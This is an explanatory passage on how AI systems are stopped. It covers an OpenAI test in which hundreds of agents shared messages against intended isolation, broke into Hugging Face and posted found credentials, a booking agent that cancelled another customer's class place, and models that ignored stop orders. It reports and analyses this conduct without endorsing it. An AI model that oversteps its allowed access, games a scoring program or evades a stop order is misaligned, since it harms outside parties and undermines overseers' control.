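The early explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR and Redwood Research, another research group, later examined the agents' behaviour. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the law on halting machines, quotes their somewhat different conclusion that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scoring program worked. The two groups found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

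The difference matters because the scoring program determines what counts as success. An agent that understands this program may be able to earn the score without doing the exercise, which would be specification gaming even if the agent never saw an answer. METR and Redwood did the work at OpenAI's request and, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, examined only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their conclusion doesn't explain what the agents did in May or why staff let the tests continue in June.

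OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve their exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of those exercises. Both can be true, because an agent can pursue a score in ways that defeat the purpose of the test.

Of the three faults in the sorcerer's apprentice story, the spreadsheet job comes closest to the one where the machine never registers that its task is done. The agent couldn't finish the job and had no instruction about when to give up. Asimov's Speedy lacked that instruction too. OpenAI's report lists persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment. An agent that never gives up may treat a security barrier as part of the problem, though some persistence is necessary because an agent that stopped at the first missing file would be little use.

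The break-in also involved a failure to stop the machine, mostly by people. On 27 June, staff could have ended the run but chose not to. In July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and then started more agents. It had trained some of them while the message board was in use, so they may already have learned to look for a message board. Nobody had told the agents to stop, so this isn't evidence that they resisted shutdown.

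The incident is reasonable evidence that agents can overreach when they hit an obstacle in a task, though it is a poor guide to how often commercial agents do so. The agent with the spreadsheet hadn't been asked to attack anything, and Hugging Face was a real company with no part in the test. Sceptics can fairly object that OpenAI asked its models to break into computers and removed some of their safeguards. OpenAI says that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the attack. Thickstun, who regards such company reports as a sales pitch, also told Anadolu that OpenAI might gain from regulation that put the largest companies at the centre of oversight.

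### A place in a Pilates class

The Australian gym booking did much less harm, but it involved an ordinary user. According to Anadolu, the agent booked further ahead than the gym allowed and cancelled the other customer's reservation to move its user up the waiting list.

None of the three faults explains the harm, and an off switch would have helped only if the user had been watching when the agent decided to cancel somebody else's place. Schneier imagines the same agent getting a passenger onto a full flight by altering the airline's database, and says such agents "are not trying to be malicious". The evidence is thin, since it is a second-hand report of one event. The report doesn't give the user's exact instructions, so readers cannot tell whether he had encouraged the agent to get a place by any means.

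### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez, a professor of law at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, started with 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He excluded 187 in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

The figure of 972 includes incidents in which no machine ran on like the broom, because under his rules an action counts as a stop only if it interrupts the harm. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the harm was already over, so the case counts as one without a stop. Most of the incidents concern information, such as deepfakes, defamation and biased classification, rather than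 machines carrying out a task.

In the October version of the study, 340 of the 972 incidents had a stop that nobody used. In the other 632, about 52% of all the incidents in the study, a stop was possible but nobody had put one in place. Perez found no case in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. Financial Express, summarizing the September version, incorrectly reported that all 972 lacked a usable stop.

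Only 32 of the 241 stops came from an automatic cut-off built into the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, governments and regulators ordered 58 stops, and courts ordered 41. Cloud or platform companies cut off another 34 systems.

### Whether the missing part is legal

The study is best known for claiming that the usual obstacle was a lack of legal authority. Perez judged that in 506 of the 632 incidents without a stop in place, the technical means to stop the system existed, but nobody could legally use them or require somebody else to. His main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Turning it off would have been easy, but the courts that heard complaints about it left it in use, and no other body was responsible for suspending it. In the other 126 incidents, engineers would have had to build a new way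 to stop the system.

The result is very different for agents, among which he counts driverless cars and patrolling robots.

| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Missing stop was legal | Missing stop was technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic, such as a tool that only produces an output | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

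For agents, the missing part was technical in 30 of 35 incidents. Even this is weak evidence about software like OpenAI's, because 23 of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The data also end in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. In the whole collection, Perez found only two systems that resisted being stopped or corrected. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was a chatbot that kept bringing up a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it.

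Perez's classification of the incidents is also open to doubt. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports separately and classified each incident under fixed rules. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether it could have been stopped in only 60%. The second figure is equivalent to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had written beforehand and decided the hardest cases himself. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which Claude and Codex agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed the classification of five.

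Perez has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, and one of his rules strongly affects that split. He counts deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as legal gaps because the law lacks a duty to remove them that works across borders. He acknowledges that someone who mainly blames the lack of a reliable way to detect deepfakes would call many of the same cases technical. He reports that the overall pattern holds for the incidents on which both AI systems agreed, but two systems applying the same rule would reproduce any bias in it.

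The 80% figure is probably too high. The database collects events that went wrong, so it may miss cases where a technician notices a runaway program and quietly shuts it down. The study is therefore better evidence of who stops harmful systems than of how often someone stops them.

### What a stop has to reach

Knight could have stopped its losses by cutting the router's connection to the exchanges. An AI agent may have no single connection to cut. A company may run the agent's program on a rented server, use a model on another company's computers, and give the agent access to several other companies' services. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene.

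| Where the stop takes effect | What it may leave unfinished | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Instructions it has already issued | The model's developer |
| The agent's access to tools | Attempts to use another tool | The company using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | A restart on another server | That company or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The agent's program and requests already sent | The model's developer |
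| The processors | Work on chips that somebody already has | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | Effects outside the building; loss of records | The utility or data centre |

Actions already waiting in a queue are the easiest to overlook. The software frameworks used to build agents offer controls for pausing, cancelling or timing out a job. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports tests of six widely used frameworks, none of which reliably held back the actions that these controls seem to cover. A common fault appeared when an agent worked on two things in parallel. For example, if an agent has to pay an invoice and notify the supplier, a request for approval might pause the payment while the notice goes out anyway, and refusing the payment afterwards would not recall the notice.

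Even a perfectly obedient model would have this weakness, because the software around it carries out the actions. The laboratory tests in which models accepted or refused an order to stop therefore cover only part of the problem.

A stop also has to reach tasks that the agent has handed to others, including agents it started itself. Credentials can still work after all those tasks have stopped. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where agents in later tests could pick them up. Cancelling the credentials made them useless to every agent, which shutting down the agent that found them would not have done. Jim Sherlock, a security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, recommends credentials that expire after a fixed time, so that access ends even if nobody remembers to withdraw it.

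Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Knight still owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares after the router stopped. Perez suggests a delay before some actions become final, for example by holding a bank transfer or keeping deleted files recoverable. The delay would apply only where the possible harm justifies it. A gym could easily do this by asking customers to confirm a cancellation, which would have protected the person who lost a place in the class.

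### Who may give the order

Giving everyone permission to stop a machine doesn't ensure that anyone will. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a subway station near Boston. Perez recounts that people walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and the man later died. The danger was visible and no one needed authority to act. With an AI agent, the danger may be hard to see and several organisations may each control a part, which makes it even easier for everyone to leave the decision to someone else.

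Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After an incident of a kind defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate measures. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

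Such an order probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. The attack ended on 13 July, and for another week nobody knew whose agents had carried it out, so the Secretary wouldn't have known which company to call. An order would also come far too late for an error like Knight's, which took 45 minutes. The bill's duty to build the controls in advance is more useful, since the developer's own staff could use them as soon as they noticed a problem. But OpenAI's staff were already able to stop the tests on 27 June, and they needed a rule for when to do so.

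Congress had not passed the bill by early October 2026. A separate Senate bill, announced in September, proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems, according to IT Brew. The White House accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September recommends audits and internal controls but, as Perez notes, has no provision for halting a system. In their own safety policies, developers mostly promise to delay or withhold a model. The three policies Perez examined, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, don't commit the companies to stopping a model that is already running.

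California has moved more slowly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most capable models. The order also says that an independent party should keep verifying that the mechanisms work, and Financial Express reports that four outside experts are advising the state. The recommendations would not themselves give the state power to stop a model. The state came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Newsom vetoed it.

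The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications, be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The company that supplies the system must provide this control, and the organisation using the system must suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. However, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

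Even then, the Act will leave most of the decision to private companies. Perez points out that no public authority may press the button, although authorities can order a company to withdraw a system from the market. The Act also doesn't define a safe state. For a robot arm, that might mean standing still. For an agent moving a hospital's records, stopping halfway could leave some patients' files in neither the old system nor the new one.

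Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown when lives are in imminent danger. This avoids waiting for one particular official, but it leaves no agency clearly responsible for watching for the danger.

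The machine needs a way to confirm that an order comes from someone with the authority to give it. In the coding tests, some models obeyed false orders to stop and others ignored genuine ones they couldn't check. Perez argues that the checking and the stopping should both happen outside the agent, so that the agent can't decide whether the order applies or disable the control that enforces it.

### What it costs to stop

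People hesitate to stop a system partly because others depend on it. Knight's router handled at least 1% of all trading in American-listed shares. Disconnecting it would have interrupted orders that seven of its eight servers were processing correctly. In hindsight the interruption was plainly worth it, but the staff had to weigh a guaranteed disruption against a problem whose size they didn't yet know.

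A similar drawback appeared in June 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Officials said someone had shown a way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had gone only to a small group that included people defending computer networks, and they lost it too. Access returned in stages by 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method. Perez observes that hardly any law on stopping AI specifies what evidence should allow a system to start again.

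Shutting down a model becomes more disruptive as more services rely on it. A hospital might use it to sort emergency patients and a bank to approve payments, and a shutdown meant for one dangerous agent could halt both. The vetoed California bill would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without AI. This backup would be expensive and might never be needed, but without it the people in charge may find a shutdown too harmful to order.

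A narrower order could suspend one account or one agent's credentials while leaving the model available to other users. This works when somebody knows which agent is at fault. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch would be like trying to "shut down the internet globally". He advises companies to control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's, which is how Hugging Face ended the attack.

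### Practising the stop

An organisation can test whether it can stop an AI agent by telling it to stop when nothing is wrong, then checking that it has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill. The article argues that agents should have no access to important systems until they pass, and that organisations should test agents in teams, since OpenAI's agents did things together that nobody had expected of them separately.

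Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a drill for an internet provider. An employee gives a test agent several harmless, simulated changes to make, including a message to a supplier and an account update, both held in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then checks, without relying on the agent's own status display, whether the queued actions and any delegated tasks stopped, the credentials no longer work, and the logs recorded it all. A drill like this could reveal the fault described in *Stop Means Stop*, because it checks what happened instead of relying on the control's name.

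Both articles recommend such drills, but neither reports results from companies that have tried them. A drill with harmless changes can't show how an agent would behave when it has nearly finished something valuable, which is when some models in the coding tests were most likely to carry on. It also wouldn't help with agents the organisation doesn't know it is running.

Drills may be most useful for the people involved. Before its disaster, Knight confirmed that the safety controls on its list worked as intended, but it didn't ask what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. If the staff had practised that case once, they might have found that nobody knew when to disconnect the router, and agreed to disconnect it first and look for the cause afterwards.
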